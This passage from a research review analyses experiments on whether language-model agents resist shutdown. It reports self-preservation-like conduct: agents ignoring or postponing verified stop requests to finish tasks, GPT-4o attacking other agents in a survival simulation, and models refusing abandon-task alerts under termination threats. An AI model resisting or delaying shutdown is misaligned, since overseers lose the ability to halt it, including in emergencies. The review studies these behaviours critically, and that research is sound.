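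However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the signature, because the main runs also listed stopping as an available action and attached a reminder about verification to every request. Either could have drawn the model's attention to the request. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without the check, the model continued its task without formally postponing or refusing.

### The reasons models gave

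Another language model sorted the non-compliant responses in the main runs by the stated reason for not stopping. The table shows the percentage in each category.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
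| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

The first two rows, which both concern unfinished work, together account for 26% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 27% on Terminal-Bench and 34% on SWE-chat. Since non-compliance was rare, that is between two and ten responses per 1,000 tests. The table has no row for a wish to keep running, so any such answers would be under "Other". Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real cause of a response.

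Comparing the six requests gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the models' explanations. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when models were told only that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, with no instruction to stop. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop and not continue with the task. If unclear wording were the main problem, the direct order should have worked better. The result makes more sense if models carry on because they still have a task to complete, since a cancellation removes the task.

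This pattern did not always hold. In runs without the signature check, non-compliance was lowest when the agent received a message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. It was highest, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, when the agent received a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget, even though the warning included an instruction to stop immediately. In the main runs, Kimi responded to this warning by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

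A model might respond this way if its training had taught it to finish before a length limit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment did not compare models trained with and without such limits. A model could also read a budget warning as permission to use the remaining 5% of the budget.

Non-compliance also varied with when the request arrived, but the pattern differed between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, where more responses claimed that the work was almost done. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of the early non-compliance there came from Qwen, which often called the request suspicious.

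Doubts about who sent the request cannot explain all of these cases. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it to submit a fix it had finished. A delay of a few seconds for the submission might be acceptable in ordinary use, but it would be a problem in an emergency.

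Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real transcripts from deployed systems scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to these judges as ordinary use. The tested models might have judged the transcripts differently.

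The experiment measured how a model responded to a request to stop after receiving it, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have counted as fully compliant. The software also blocked any further commands, and it recorded a decision to stop without ending a lasting process. The tests therefore measured willingness to stop, not the ability to prevent a shutdown.

### Putting survival in the prompt

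Other researchers have described death or termination to a model and watched what it did. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, an older simulation of creatures competing for food. Agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

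In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step, so killing the other immediately could extend an agent's life from about 20 steps to about 40 at most. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

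The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected genuine survival instincts instead of strategic play. But the agent faced the same loss of energy and the same death in both versions, so a robust drive to keep the character alive should have persisted. The result fits at least as well with a model that writes what seems appropriate to the scene described, which was a desperate struggle in one version and a game in the other.

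Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked at the same rate in both versions, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which version stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from attacking.

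In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the route crossed a poison zone, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. Masumori and Ikegami treat the refusals as self-preservation overriding a task. However, the prompt included a warning that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die. An agent whose only goal was the task would also have had a reason to hold back if it expected to die before reaching the treasure.

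Both tests concern the death of a character. The process running the model was never at risk, and the prompts did not imply that it was.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a simulated computer system, with ten maintenance tasks in a row. In some runs, they warned the model in the prompt that it would be terminated if fewer than 70% of its tests passed, and warned it again whenever the rate fell below that level. In others, they warned it that someone would review the work for shortcuts. They then used a language model to search the records for power-seeking, which included resisting shutdown, acquiring unnecessary access and concealing actions.

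| Condition | Tasks with flagged power-seeking, out of 700 |
|---|---|
| Neither warning | 14 (2.00%) |
| Termination threat only | 7 (1.00%) |
| Review warning only | 15 (2.14%) |
| Both warnings | 15 (2.14%) |

The threat did not increase power-seeking overall, and the numbers are too small to show a reduction. Human reviewers later rejected 11 of the 51 flagged cases. They also judged that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's cases came from confusion about which task it was supposed to do.

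The threat did change what some models worked on. After finishing a task, Claude Opus 4.6 often compared its pass rate with the 70% threshold, then went back to repair earlier failures. It did this much more often when the prompt contained the threat, and it wrote explicitly that it was trying to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues call this self-preservation, but the threat also gave the model a performance target. The model might have made the same repairs if the prompt had set a 70% target without mentioning termination. Testing that prompt would have separated the two explanations.

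If Opus was trying to avoid termination, it did so by doing the assigned work better. A survival incentive can lead to better work when good work is the easiest way to keep running, just as CartPole's reward trains an agent to balance the pole.

In the same study, the models also received a security alert that ordered them to abandon their task and included a verification code mentioned in their original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Opus's stated reason was that an attacker could have copied the code, since the alert arrived as a user message. In its refusals, GPT-5.2 required a signed alert. These refusals look like the doubts about authority in the software tests, where a signature that the model could check greatly reduced non-compliance.

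Grok 4's refusals are harder to explain this way. It called the alert an attempt to bypass its safety rules, but it refused about twice as often when the termination threat was included. Abandoning the task could have lowered its pass rate, so it may have been protecting its score, its continued operation or both. Each model had only ten runs per condition, so this result is more a reason to run a larger test than evidence of a survival motive.

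### Unfinished tasks, unclear instructions and human text

The explanation with the most support is that models resisted shutdown because their task was unfinished. This accounts for the high rates of resistance among models that had to stop in the middle of a list of problems, the low rates after a cancellation, and many of the reasons the models gave. It also fits their training, which usually rewards completing the task. But the prompts in these tests told the models to do the work, so a model that had only learned to follow instructions could behave the same way without any drive to finish.

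Resistance of this kind can still be dangerous, as Russell's coffee example suggests. If an agent works out in each new task that a shutdown would prevent success, it could resist in many settings without ever valuing its own existence. The main practical difference from an agent that does value its existence is that a clear instruction, or the end of the task, should remove the motive to resist.

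Unclear instructions explain part of the maths result, because resistance fell sharply when researchers stated which instruction took priority. They explain less of the software results, where even a direct and verified request sometimes failed. The two explanations also overlap, because a model has to choose between instructions to finish and to stop only if the goal of finishing still affects what it does next.

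Masumori and Ikegami instead favour human writing as the source. People often write about avoiding danger and competing for resources, and a model that learns to predict such writing may absorb the reasoning in it. Fortune (2026) reports a similar explanation from University of California researchers for cases in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models could be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, including strangers.

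Neither study tested this by changing the models' training text. Hao and Ho's experiment with statements about the word "I" provides better evidence. It shows that text alone can change a model's answers about shutdown, but it doesn't show that ordinary human writing has this effect.

### Shutdown avoidance from unrelated training

Training on other subjects can have the same effect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking sets of about 150 questions and answers that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate the answers, then measured eight unrelated behaviours, including giving answers that resist shutdown.

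A study with human experts used 64 of these sets, eight for each behaviour. About 43 of the 64 (67%) made the model give more answers that resisted shutdown. Only eight of the 64 had come from a search for that effect, so at least 35 of the other 56 produced it by accident.

This does not mean that most training makes a model want to survive. The untrained model often responded to questions about shutdown with disclaimers or standard refusals, and Ye and colleagues believe that further training simply made it more willing to answer. Once a model starts answering, some of its answers will count as resistance. The rate also doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers had already selected training sets with side effects. They tested single answers, mostly from small models, and some effects did not reappear when they repeated the training.

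Reward can also cause this kind of spread. Yang and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues, who found that models trained to exploit flaws in their reward may go on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims. Such a model might also come to resist shutdown, even if its reward never depended on episode length.

These results make it harder to trace shutdown resistance to survival-linked reward. If a model resisted shutdown more after training on a game in which its character could die, the cause might be the reward for staying alive, the stories about death, or a greater willingness to answer questions that it used to deflect. Comparing the model before and after that training could not show which.

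None of the experiments in this section trained a language model on survival-linked reward and then tested its response to an unfamiliar shutdown. In the closest one, Cullen and colleagues trained a small model with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, and it later usually chose to influence a human overseer. But the test prompts still attached a reward to each option, so the model may only have kept picking the option with the highest expected reward, as it had been trained to do.

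A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same text game, with the same deaths in the story. The first copy would earn a reward for every turn its character stayed alive, while the second would play episodes of fixed length and earn its reward for something unrelated to survival. Researchers would then give both copies ordinary work and send them verified requests to shut down, some during a task and some after it. If the first copy resisted more often than the second, but only during tasks, the survival reward might have strengthened a general habit of finishing. If it also resisted more often after finishing, neither unfinished tasks nor the stories about death could explain the difference.
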